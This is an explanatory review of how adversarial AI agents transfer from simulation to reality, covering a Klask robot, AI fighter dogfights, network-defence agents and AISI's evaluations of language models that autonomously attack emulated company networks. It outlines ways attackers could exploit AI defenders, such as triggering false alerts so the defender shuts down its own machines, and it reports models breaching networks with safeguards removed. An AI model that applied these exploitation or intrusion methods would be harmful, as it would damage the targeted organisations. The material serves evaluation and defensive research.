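Klask is a tabletop game in which two players try to knock a small ball into each other's goal. Each player moves a striker on top of the board with a magnet held underneath. *KlaskTron* (Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot version that costs under $2,500 and fits on a desk. A motorised frame moves the magnet, and an overhead camera tracks the ball. A typical game lasts half a minute and includes about 12 blocks and strikes. Because a person can play against the robot, it is a cheap way to study physical play against an opponent.

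The robot trained in simulation against earlier versions of itself, with recent versions appearing more often. The researchers first modelled the motors as ideal devices and used domain randomisation. The policies failed immediately on the real table because they issued commands the motors could not carry out. In their tests, the researchers varied friction, bounce and the mass of the ball, but varying these settings cannot correct a simulated motor that has the wrong form.

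They then recorded less than half an hour of the real motors moving and trained a small network to predict each movement from the previous ten time steps. With this network in the simulator, the policy worked on the real table even without domain randomisation. It switched between defence and attack and scored consistently against opponents that stayed still or moved at random.

It then played ten games against a recreational human player and won one. It often chose the right direction for a shot but missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 centimetres, partly because the striker trails its magnet by about 0.4 centimetres when it changes direction. Uncertainty in the camera's estimate of the ball's position adds to the error. Human players face the same lag but had evidently learned to allow for it.

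The 9–1 score is therefore weak evidence about whether people can exploit the robot's strategy, because anyone who can hit the ball reliably has a large advantage over a player who can't. The robot won the third game and lost the last seven, which could mean that the human was learning. But the timing of a single win could also be chance, and the robot's share of possession did not decline steadily afterwards.

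The experiment also shows that competition and a simple reward, which were enough to train the drones, are not always enough. In Klask, rewarding the robot only for the outcome produced passive policies. Ramachandran and colleagues had to add rewards for useful steps, such as moving the ball towards the other goal, and fade them out as training went on.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

A dogfight is a battle between aircraft close enough for the pilots to see each other. DARPA, the US military's research agency, chose dogfighting as a first test of whether pilots could trust AI in combat. It hired the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) to run a contest between eight teams, all using the same simulated F-16.

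*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the practice opponents that APL supplied. The simplest, called Zombie, flew straight and level at a fixed speed. Scripted opponents chose from a few tactics, such as braking hard so that an attacker closing in from behind would overshoot. The best had learned by self-play against their own earlier versions.

In the final of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials on 20 August 2020, an AI built by the defence contractor Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL. If the two had been equally good, the AI would have won all five fights about 3% of the time. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lockheed Martin's entry, which came second in the contest, also won 5–0 against a graduate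 of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. The Lockheed Martin system used one network to choose, moment by moment, among three specialised policies. Luck is unlikely to explain 5–0 wins by two different systems.

The conditions suited a computer, however. The simulator gave each AI the enemy's position, speed, orientation and remaining health without sensor error, and accepted new commands 50 times a second. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset with a display that APL designed to give a pilot equivalent information, but a person still has to read and interpret the gauges. Fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality, and a pilot sitting in a chair feels none of the forces of a real turn.

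The simulated gun fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone, 2 degrees wide, in front of its nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second at a distance of d feet was

(3000 − d) / 2500,

so it was 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. This favours an attacker who can point the nose very precisely, for even a fraction of a second. Heron's AI often did so while the two aircraft flew towards each other, a difficult shot that fighter pilots seldom take.

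A pilot in a real jet also has to avoid collisions and damage to the aircraft. Defense News (2024) reports that the agents in the simulated fights had not yet learned to follow safety limits, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet, or the rules of combat training. The simulator did make an aircraft lose if it dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight with no winner after 300 seconds was a draw.

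The trials gave good evidence that AI could outfly experts under these rules. They gave much less evidence about whether the AI had weaknesses that pilots could exploit, because five fights give a pilot little chance to study an unfamiliar opponent.

### A real aircraft with a simulated enemy

The X-62A, also known as VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft and to fly under the control of AI software. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 AI flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. The AI practised dogfighting on some flights and combat beyond visual range on others, always against simulated enemies.

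These flights nearly isolated the physical error, because the aircraft and the air were real but the opponents were still programs, as in training. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the team had no major problems but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA did not publish the details, but the differences most likely came from how the aircraft responded to commands, since the opponents had not changed much.

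The Air Force also uses the flights to improve the simulator. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) describes a cycle in which the software learns in simulation, flies, then returns to the simulator to learn from the flight data. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, told Copp that "it's all guesswork" until an AI has actually flown.

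### The X-62A against a piloted F-16

In September 2023, an AI flew the X-62A against a human-piloted F-16 for two weeks. It began with defensive manoeuvres, to build confidence that it was safe, then moved on to attacks. Some fights started with the X-62A at a disadvantage. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If this was their combined speed, they would have met in just over a second if neither had turned.

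At 2,000 feet, the gun in the 2020 simulator did 40% as much damage per second as at 500 feet, so keeping real aircraft 2,000 feet apart rules out the most effective shots the earlier agents could take.

The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over those flights. Engineers could load a new version while the aircraft waited to take off, and the crew could switch between versions in the air. Because the human pilot faced a system that engineers kept changing, the results of the whole series of fights can't be attributed to a single policy.

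Two pilots sat in the X-62A, watching its systems and choosing which AI to test. They could disconnect the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights. This safety record is encouraging but short. If each flight had a one-in-eight chance of needing an intervention, 21 flights would still pass without one about 6% of the time, and only some of the 21 were dogfights.

Ryan Hefron, who ran the programme for DARPA, acknowledged that gaps remained between the simulated and real tests, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). Officials declined to give the win-loss ratio, citing "national security reasons". Hefron said the aim was to show that AI could fly safely in this setting, and that asking who won did not cover everything they had tested.

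### What officials have disclosed about the winner

No official score for the September 2023 fights has appeared since. DARPA's programme summary, *ACE*, records that the fights took place in 2023 and continued in 2024, but gives no result.

The nearest thing to a result comes from a later flight, on 2 May 2024, when Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A while it fought a piloted F-16. The crew tried three versions of the AI in 10 to 12 situations against a pilot with 2,000 to 3,000 hours of experience. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Kendall called it "roughly an even fight" and said the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot. Copp, who watched the flight, reported that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots in the air. Both statements can be true, because the versions differed and the human pilots may have too.

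Comparing this with the 5–0 result does not measure the gap between simulated and real performance, because the two contests used different AI agents and different human pilots. The later agents also had to obey safety rules, and nobody has published how the fights were scored. The gap could be large, or the safety rules could explain most of the difference in results.

Kendall also had a stake in the matter, since the Air Force was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 unmanned warplanes. His claim that the fight was even has some credibility because it is fairly modest for someone in his position.

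### Evading a missile that isn't there

In a project called Have Remy, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on AI agents that dodge missiles. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports billions of simulated missions, followed by more than 100 test points in the air. The agents first trained in simple simulators with randomised settings, and the best moved on to more accurate simulators. At least five agents flew on the X-62A in autumn 2025, over about half a dozen flights.

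James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, told Aerospace America about an agent that needed to turn left. Instead of banking left and pulling, as a pilot would, it banked right and pushed, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Manoeuvres like this might surprise a human enemy, but the surprise could wear off once other pilots had seen them.

The flights were meant to test whether the real aircraft moved as it had in simulation, and everyone Aerospace America interviewed agreed that the method had worked. But because the missile and the warning of its approach were both simulated, the flights could not show whether a real missile would miss. If the simulated missile turned more slowly than a real one, the error would be present in both training and the test, so the test would not reveal it. The participants stressed that they were not measuring how often the agents escaped, and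 that in some scenarios escape was impossible.

Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin thinks the software could fly an unmanned aircraft or take over briefly from a human pilot under attack.

### Finding a real aircraft by its heat

The next tests replaced some of the simulated information with real measurements. In April 2026, the X-62A carried an infrared sensor that tracked the heat of a T-38, a crewed two-seat training jet. The AI used the sensor's data to steer into position to intercept the T-38. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights, a total that DefenseScoop (2026) also gives.

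This removes one advantage the AI had in 2020, when the simulator supplied the enemy's exact position. Neither Lockheed Martin nor the Air Force has said how many attempts failed, so the success rate can't be compared with simulation. They also don't describe the T-38 as trying to escape or confuse the sensor. Following a real heat source is a necessary first step, but it is much easier than following an aircraft whose pilot is trying to get away.

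In parallel tests the same month, engineers put another developer's AI on the aircraft and tested stronger safety rules designed to stop an AI from crossing limits its users set. Kohler says in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that a new radar and data links will come next.

DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI was also flying a standard F-16, fitted with a kit that lets the pilot hand over control with a switch. The Air Force has converted a group of F-16s with this kit, which should allow many more flights and, later, tests with several aircraft at once.

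### An enemy who is free to deceive

The human pilot in a test flight may try hard to win, but is still a colleague. The two crews have to agree on where a fight starts and how close the aircraft may come, and both want everybody to land safely. These rules limit the opponent's options, as the set Σ does in robust adversarial training, and an enemy in a war has every reason to use tactics outside those limits.

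An enemy could jam the AI's sensors or release decoys that look like an aircraft's engine. One aircraft could pose as an easy target while another waited. An enemy might also exploit the AI's safety rules. If the AI always turned away from an oncoming aircraft at a certain distance, a pilot willing to risk a collision could fly straight at it and know when it would turn. The enemy would not have to be the better pilot to do any of this, just as the overtaking drone did not have to be fast to bring down the winner.

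An enemy who obtained the software, perhaps from a crashed aircraft, could freeze a copy and train an opponent against it in their own simulator, as researchers did with KataGo. The simulator's physics would be imperfect, so some of the tricks the opponent learned would fail in the air, but the attacker would need only a few that worked.

Finding and exploiting a weakness may be harder here than it was in Go. An attacker without a copy of the agent has to learn from real encounters, and a pilot whose experiment fails may be shot down. Lockheed Martin says it can develop and test updates in hours, so a weakness might not last long after its first use. The X-62A's crews already switch between agents in flight, and an aircraft that did so unpredictably would be harder to study. But switching would help only if the agents had different weaknesses, and many Go programs lost to the same ring of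 stones even though they had separate developers.

The Air Force could test much of this without flying more dangerously. It could give a team of pilots and engineers a frozen copy of an agent, let them spend several months in the simulator looking for the agent's weaknesses, and then fly the best attacks against the X-62A with simulated weapons. It may already have done so in secret, but it has not published a description of such a test.

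Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI dogfights as routine by September 2026, with combat beyond visual range as the next step. At those distances, an AI's only information about the enemy comes from its sensors and reports from other aircraft, so the enemy has more to gain by deceiving it. James Valpiani, who was then running DARPA's work on this, said in July 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in the confusion of modern warfare.

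## Network defence agents moved from simulators to emulated networks

Security staff who find a break-in on a company's network try to contain it by cutting off or shutting down the affected machines. An attacker may spread faster than staff can respond, so defence research agencies in several countries have supported work on agents that would contain attacks by themselves. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes the goal as fully autonomous defence, which would respond faster and rely less on people. An untrained agent would shut down machines at random, so developers usually train them in simulators.

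In the X-62A flights, a real aircraft flew against simulated enemies. The nearest equivalent in network defence is an emulated network, in which virtual machines run real software while programs simulate the attacker and the users.

### The defender's task

The defending agent shares the network with ordinary users, who send email and open files, and with an attacker, who already controls one machine and is trying to reach others. At each step, the agent receives alerts from monitoring software and chooses an action, such as isolating a machine, restoring it to a clean state or waiting. It can't directly see which machines the attacker controls, and an administrator's routine maintenance can also trigger alerts.

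*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives typical rewards of −2 when a machine is compromised, −1 for restoring one and +0.1 for leaving the network alone. Suppose the agent loses 2 points at every step while a machine stays compromised. If an alert has probability p of being genuine and n steps remain, ignoring it loses 2pn points on average, while restoring the machine loses 1.1, including the missed bonus. With ten steps left, restoring is worthwhile whenever p is above 5.5%. The right choice therefore depends on how many alerts are false. An agent trained in a simulator where nearly all alerts were genuine may restore far too many machines on a network with many false alerts.

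### What can go wrong between simulator and network

Hicks and colleagues based their paper on a workshop they ran in November 2025 with 25 experts from universities, industry and government. They divide the sim-to-real gap into a virtualisation gap and a modelling gap.

The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, including the people on it. It covers both the physical error, which here means mistakes in simulating machines and software, and the opponent error. The modelling gap comes from how developers turn the job into a reinforcement learning problem, and it would remain even if the agent trained on a perfect copy of the network.

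Some simulators give the agent unrealistic information, such as which machines the attacker has compromised. Workshop participants called these "magic" observations because no real monitoring tool can supply them. The agent's actions can be unrealistic too. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) notes that CybORG, one of the most widely used simulators, lacks the range of actions that human defenders have. Many simulators also make the attacker and defender take turns. On a real network, both can act at any time, and some actions take much longer than others.

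The order of turns can greatly affect a defender's score. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, trained defenders in MiniCAGE, a lightweight version of a CybORG task with 13 machines, where the best possible score is zero. A defender trained to move before the attacker scored −17.2 when it moved first and −72.7 when it moved second. The score of a defender trained to move second dropped much less, from −15.8 to −21.0, when it moved first.

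### The same network with a different attacker

According to Hicks and colleagues, developers of these simulators have settled on a task in which the defender faces one or more attackers with fixed strategies. They base this on their knowledge of the field rather than a count. McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security. In 23 papers the researchers failed to deal with changes in the environment over time, and in another 13 they dealt with only some of these changes. Most often they left out changes in the behaviour of other actors, for example by using an attacker who never changes.

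That count is only rough evidence about network defence. Seven of the 66 papers cover the subject, and the review excludes work that trains several agents at once, where attackers that learn are most likely to appear. Hicks and McFadden also co-wrote both papers, so the papers' agreement is not independent.

McFadden and colleagues also measured the effect of changing only the attacker. MiniCAGE has two scripted attackers. B-line heads straight for the most important server, while Meander tries to take over the whole network on the way there.

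| Defender trained against | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 |

The defender trained against B-line scored 85 points worse against Meander than against B-line. About half of that gap is because Meander is a harder opponent, since even the defender trained against it scored −61.0. The other 43 points were lost because the defender had trained against a different attacker. The simulated network was identical in training and testing, so more accurate simulation software would not have prevented any of that 43-point loss.

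Training against both attackers spread the defender's losses more evenly but hardly reduced them. When the test mixed the two attackers, the defender trained on both scored −60.2 and the one trained only against B-line scored −61.4, a difference well within the margin of error.

Some researchers use an attacker that changes its strategy. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) describes RedSwitch, which starts with the Meander strategy and switches to B-line after a random number of steps. RedSwitch is still scripted, because the defender's actions don't affect when it switches.

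### Two hours on a network of 37 machines

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, moved agents from a simulator to an emulated network of 37 virtual machines to test them. The network ran on a platform that the Swedish Defence Research Agency uses for security exercises. The earlier tests of this kind that the researchers found had each used fewer than ten machines.

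The agents trained for 2 million steps in simulation, where the attacker's strategy, its starting point and the layout of the network varied. A defender on the emulated network checked for new alerts every 30 seconds, so 2 million steps there would have taken nearly two years.

The attacker was Lore, a program that chooses and carries out real attacks. In its guided setting, Lore targeted only machines on the fastest route to the payroll server. In its exploratory setting, it chose targets more randomly and could use more techniques. Other programs acted as users, who exchanged email, opened files and used internal websites, and as an administrator, who occasionally logged in to machines remotely.

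A defender could turn a machine off or block its traffic to and from other parts of the network. It had no command to undo either action, so a mistake early in an episode could lower its score considerably. To calculate the score, the researchers rated the importance of each machine's confidentiality, integrity and availability from 1 to 5. At every step that an attacker controlled a machine, the defender lost points equal to the machine's confidentiality and integrity ratings. It lost points equal to the availability rating while the machine was off, or half as many if the machine was only blocked.

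The defender loses 7 points for each step the payroll server is under the attacker's control, 5 when it is turned off and 2.5 when it is blocked. A two-hour episode has about 240 steps, so a defender that turned the server off at the start and left it off would lose about 1,200 points.

The researchers tested four automated defenders. One did nothing, and another followed a simple rule of acting against any machine that an alert pointed to. The other two had learned by reinforcement learning, one of them with false and missing alerts added to its training at a rate of 1%. The researchers ran 134 episodes, about 30 for each defender. They also gave the job to five people with experience analysing computer logs, three against the guided attacker and two against the exploratory one.

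These are the average scores with simulated users present. A score closer to zero is better, and the brackets show how much the attacker's access and the defender's actions contributed to each score.

| Defender | Guided attacker | Exploratory attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −2,883 (−2,883, 0) | −10,875 (−10,875, 0) |
| Simple rule | −9,525 (−1,479, −8,046) | −12,157 (−2,050, −10,107) |
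| Trained | −13,205 (−1,435, −11,770) | −14,270 (−1,815, −12,456) |
| Trained with noise | −5,812 (−1,655, −4,157) | −8,597 (−3,032, −5,565) |
| People | −2,956 (−2,141, −815) | −2,875 (−1,806, −1,069) |

### Why doing nothing did so well

Against the guided attacker, doing nothing scored better than every automated defender. The attacker took over few valuable machines, so a defender had little damage to prevent and could lose many points by acting. The agent trained with noise reduced the attacker's damage from 2,883 points to 1,655 but caused 4,157 points of disruption. It would have scored better than doing nothing only if disruption had counted for less than a third as much.

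The exploratory attacker did nearly four times as much damage when nobody stopped it, and the agent trained with noise was the only automated defender that did better against it than doing nothing. That agent's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4,745. If the episodes were spread evenly over the test conditions, its average comes from only seven or eight episodes, and its lead of 2,278 points is about 1.3 standard errors. The lead could easily be due to chance, although the agent also came out ahead when there were no simulated users.

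People did far better than any automated defender against the exploratory attacker. Against the guided attacker, they scored about the same as a defender that did nothing, and only one of the three people did better. Five people are a small sample, but their scores were close together, between −2,372 and −3,497, and similar against both attackers. They lost more points to the guided attacker than any automated defender that took action, but made up for it by leaving harmless machines alone.

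### Harmless users and false alerts

The attacker's setting had the largest effect on every defender's score, but harmless users also accounted for much of the loss. Against the guided attacker, adding users lowered the score of the agent trained with noise from −3,214 to −5,812, the simple rule's from −4,721 to −9,525, and the other trained agent's from −6,307 to −13,205. Most of the added loss came from defenders turning off or blocking machines because of false alerts. The attacker also did more damage against two of the three defenders, perhaps because it had more time while they dealt with users.

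Users lowered scores much less against the exploratory attacker, by 5% to 14%. This attacker scanned the staff's computers and tried to connect to them even when it couldn't take them over, so it set off many of the same alerts that users would have.

The researchers measured the false-alert rate by running the network with no attacker. Each type of alert appeared falsely in 1.7% of steps without users and in 3.3% with them. Even the agent trained with noise had trained at less than a third of the false-alert rate it met with users. Since the users don't adapt to the defender, a team could reduce this error by recording more user activity and retraining the agent with a higher false-alert rate.

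Some of the other differences were accidents. The researchers forgot to install monitoring software on the machine where Lore started, so no defender could see what happened there or remove the attacker completely, whereas a good defender in the simulator could shut the attacker out. A technical error also prevented one type of alert from ever reaching the defenders.

Part of the training did carry over well. The agents represented the network as a graph of machines, accounts and connections, which let them handle additions and removals without retraining. Removing machines before an episode didn't significantly affect any defender's performance. However, Nyberg and colleagues don't give simulated scores to compare with the emulated ones, so their experiment doesn't show how much performance the agents lost in the move.

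The researchers' mishaps show how such tests can go wrong. For several rounds Lore was hardly attacking, and the researchers assumed that the defenders were blocking it. They discovered the fault only when the defender that does nothing did very well. In an early version, the simulated users could turn machines back on and kept undoing the defender's work. The researchers removed this ability, though they admit that real users with poor security training might do the same.

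### The origin of the 66% figure

Given the problems with simulators, an obvious alternative is to train on the emulated network. Du and Kiekintveld (2026) did this in *FOE-Dreamer* with a network of eight machines. They call it an "operational network", meaning real software in a realistic set-up, with no real attackers or users.

A 66% success rate for policies moved from a simulator to an emulated network has been cited to show that simulator training transfers badly. The figure comes from the original CybORG report (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021) and describes attackers. Standen and colleagues trained 21 agents to break into a Windows machine on a three-machine network with no defender. They then ran each agent ten times on virtual machines, and 139 of the 210 attempts succeeded.

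Nearly half of the agents succeeded every time, but four never did. Without those four, the success rate would have been 82%. One of the failed agents never learned to route its attack around a firewall, probably because it had come to rely on a detail that the simulator showed and the emulated network didn't. This is physical error. There could be no opponent error because no defender was present. It is hard to tell how large the drop was, because training stopped as soon as an agent had broken in within ten steps, and the report gives no simulated success rate for the finished agents.

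The 66% is therefore fair evidence that simulated network software can mislead an agent, but it isn't a transfer rate for defenders and can't be combined with the results from the 37-machine network. Hicks and colleagues mention a more relevant case, a British project that moved a defending agent from a simulator to a system of virtual machines and physical hardware. It had some success, but only after a lot of engineering work.

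### Training on the emulated network

Du and Kiekintveld's agent, FOE-Dreamer, trained for three days on eight copies of the network at once. An episode lasted about eight minutes, so it can't have completed many more than 4,000. Most kinds of reinforcement learning need far more practice than that, so FOE-Dreamer learns a model that predicts what the network will do next and practises mostly on the model's predictions.

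The model is a kind of simulator, but it learns from the emulated network and keeps updating as new data arrives. Li, El Rami and colleagues had already generated a simulator automatically from an emulated network in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023).

FOE-Dreamer's model separately tracks the effects of the defender's actions, the activity of ordinary users and the behaviour of the attacker. If a user's login triggers alerts just as the agent isolates a machine, a model that doesn't separate these factors may learn that isolating machines causes alerts. Tracking users separately makes it more likely that the model will learn that the login was responsible.

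The agent uses a neural network to judge what kind of attacker it faces from its own recent observations and actions. During training, the researchers supply the attacker's actual next action and target, and the network learns to predict them. After training, it has to work from the alerts alone.

The test had two scripted attackers. "Avoidant" leaves a machine at the first sign that it might be a trap, while "Enticed" carries on if there is something valuable to gain. The defender can set up decoys, such as a fake login service. A decoy can drive Avoidant away with little disruption, but stopping Enticed often requires isolating a machine, which disrupts its users.

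After three days, FOE-Dreamer lost an average of 48 points per episode against Avoidant, compared with 102 and 118 for two standard reinforcement learning methods, Rainbow and IQN. Against Enticed it lost 38, compared with 76 and 84. A set of rules based on expert practice lost 138 against Avoidant and 88 against Enticed. Doing nothing lost 178 and 285, which made it the worst option against both attackers, unlike on the Swedish network. Whether an agent should beat doing nothing depends heavily on how much damage the attacker can do and how many points the designers deduct for disruption.

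Du and Kiekintveld also removed parts of FOE-Dreamer to see what each contributed. With a single undivided model and no network for judging the attacker, it lost 78 points against Avoidant, 24 fewer than Rainbow. Adding that network saved another 16 points, and separating out the users saved 14. Against Enticed, each of these additions saved 10. So the largest part of the gain over Rainbow came from practising on a learned model, though knowing the opponent clearly helped. FOE-Dreamer also learned from the attacker's true actions during training, which Rainbow and IQN did not have.

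All three methods trained on the emulated network, so the comparison doesn't show that training there is better than training in a simulator. Du and Kiekintveld explicitly exclude attackers who adapt to the finished defender, and they didn't test any type of attacker that was missing from training. The agent's ability to tell Avoidant attackers from Enticed ones could become a weakness. An attacker who knew about it might retreat from a few decoys at the start to look cautious, then go straight for the database. The researchers saw the agent switch back and forth between isolating and rebooting a machine when it was unsure which type it faced, and an attacker could try to prolong that uncertainty.

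### From one simulator to another

Every simulator represents a network differently, so an agent trained in one usually can't even run in another. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) treats this as the same problem as moving an agent from a simulator to a real network, and studies it with attack agents.

The researchers wrote a translation layer that describes both simulators in terms of the usual stages of an attack, such as finding machines, breaking into them and stealing data. The agent chooses a machine to attack further, and the layer turns that choice into the matching command in the new simulator. Because the same measurement can still take very different values in the two simulators, the researchers added a neural network that learns to re-express the observations so that another neural network can't identify which simulator they came from.

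An agent trained in the CyberWheel simulator was then tested in two others without retraining. In NetSecGame, which resembles CyberWheel, it won 47.4% of episodes with the translation layer alone and 45.2% with the extra network added. Without either it won 13.5%, and random actions won 0.2%. In CyberBattleSim, which is much less similar to CyberWheel, the agent won none of 20 episodes with the translation layer alone and all 20 with both.

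One agent won 60.5% of the time in CyberWheel and 45.2% in NetSecGame. Another won 99.1% in CyberWheel but only 47.4% in NetSecGame, so much of its skill must have been specific to CyberWheel. Saika and colleagues leave full tests on emulated machines to future work. They expect further problems there, including attack tools that don't match the installed software and results that arrive late.

### An attacker who studies the defender

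Every attacker in these tests was a program that had not trained against the agent it faced. The only people involved were the five who defended the Swedish network, so none of the tests included a human attacker who learned the defender's habits.

The agents that Nyberg and colleagues tested always take the action they rate highest, so the same alerts and network data produce the same response every time. An attacker with a copy of an agent could probably exploit this by working out in advance which alerts lead to which shutdowns.

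The attacker might not need to break into anything else after that. Against the guided attacker, the agent trained without noise lost its own network 11,770 points through shutdowns and blocked traffic, while the attacker would have caused a loss of only 2,883 if left alone. Somebody who wanted to stop the organisation working could set off alerts on one machine after another and let the defender turn the machines off. The exploratory attacker came close to this by accident when it scanned computers it couldn't enter. Nyberg and colleagues warn that automated defenders may give attackers new openings, though they didn't test any.

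Hicks and colleagues recommend training attackers and defenders against each other where feasible, and McFadden and colleagues make a similar recommendation. Designers would have to decide what to reward the simulated attacker for. If it earns points only for stealing data, training does not reward it for learning to provoke shutdowns. If it earns a point for every point the defender loses, including through disruption, the contest is zero-sum and self-play's guarantee could apply, but only against techniques the simulated attacker could use. The resulting defender might also be needlessly cautious against attackers who only steal data.

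With few changes, the Swedish experiment could directly test whether human attackers learn to exploit the agent. Experienced attackers could take Lore's place and play repeated two-hour sessions against the same frozen agent, and they could study its past responses between sessions. If the agent's losses grew from one session to the next, while those of a defender that does nothing stayed level, the attackers would be learning to exploit it.

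## Cyberattack agents tested on networks without defenders

Language models can now carry out long cyberattacks by themselves, and governments want to measure how dangerous this makes them. Testers can't let a model attack a real company, so they use a cyber range, an emulated network built for practice attacks. Trained network defenders usually practise against a scripted attacker, but on most cyber ranges the attacker has no opponent. A model's score on such a range may be much higher than its success rate against an organisation that actively defends its network.

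### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first surveying the machines to controlling the whole network, and AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

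Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts in tests published in May. The earlier version finished 3, but the rise is weak evidence of improvement by itself, since two equally good models would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, an industrial range that no model had completed before.

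AISI concluded from the April result that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once somebody had given it access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI also cautioned that the model's failure on Cooling Tower in April was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because it had got stuck among the ordinary computers.

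In a long attack, even a slightly watchful defender could make a large difference. Suppose that at each of the 32 steps a defender has probability d of noticing the attack and ending it. An attacker that finishes 60% of its attempts when nobody is watching would then finish a share

0.6 × (1 − d)³².

That is 31% if d is 2%, 12% if d is 5%, and 2% if d is 10%. Lobel and Parr's worst case for the simulation lemma shrinks in the same way. Real detection is less even, because some steps are much noisier than others, and a model penalized for triggering alerts might choose quieter steps.

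### Zero Energy

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes AISI's hardest range so far. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build the range and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The range simulates a company that keeps its corporate, management and research systems separate and reserves a special workstation for administrators. The model starts on a machine connected to the network, with no login for the company's systems, and has to gain administrative control of the research systems.

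AISI tested three OpenAI models without the safeguards that limit hacking help in the public versions. The run counts below come from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the times and costs from Zorz.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
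| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra early. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do on its earlier ranges. AISI had spent five months preparing Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time.

A model with a true success rate below 78% would win all 12 runs less than 5% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain these scores. The larger uncertainty is how well the range represents a real organisation.

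In Zero Energy, AISI added automated endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that looks for suspicious activity, but no security team watches the network and no person or AI responds to an attack. In April, AISI had said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. The models beat a well-built network, which is a big advance on The Last Ones, but nobody was trying to stop them. The median run took 15.4 hours, which might have given a security team time to come in the next morning, read the overnight alerts and cut the attacker off. The fastest run, at 5 hours and 18 minutes, would have left less time.

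The range's set-up also helped the models. A misconfigured router let them pose as a machine already inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking through the outer machines. AISI had also switched off some Windows security features, including one that protects stored credentials, because they worked badly on the range's virtual machines. AISI regards the models as having effectively started with a foothold inside the company, and plans to test attacks from outside and from a foothold separately in the next version.

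AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget, better tools or a human helper could all improve a model's performance. That is reasonable for this network, but the same model could do worse on a network with a security team.

### An AI defender on the same network

Running the same attack with and without a defender is the most direct way to measure the defender's effect. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues did this in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), using language models as both attackers and defenders. Most of the researchers work for two security companies, one of which supplied some of the networks, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

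The attacker received an entry point and a set of objectives, but no script. The defender worked at the same time, fixing weaknesses, watching for intrusions and responding to them. The researchers tried one defender on a machine the attacker was likely to pass through, a separate defender on every machine, and a single defender with full control of the network. On the test networks, they counted flags, which are pieces of data placed on target machines to prove an attacker got there. In two professional training exercises, they counted the machines the attacker took over.

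| Network | Without a defender | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Test network, 6 machines | 100% of flags | 0% |
| Test network, 30 machines | 100% of flags | 0% |
| Military intelligence exercise | 16 machines taken over | 0 |
| Enterprise exercise | 11 machines taken over | About 6 |

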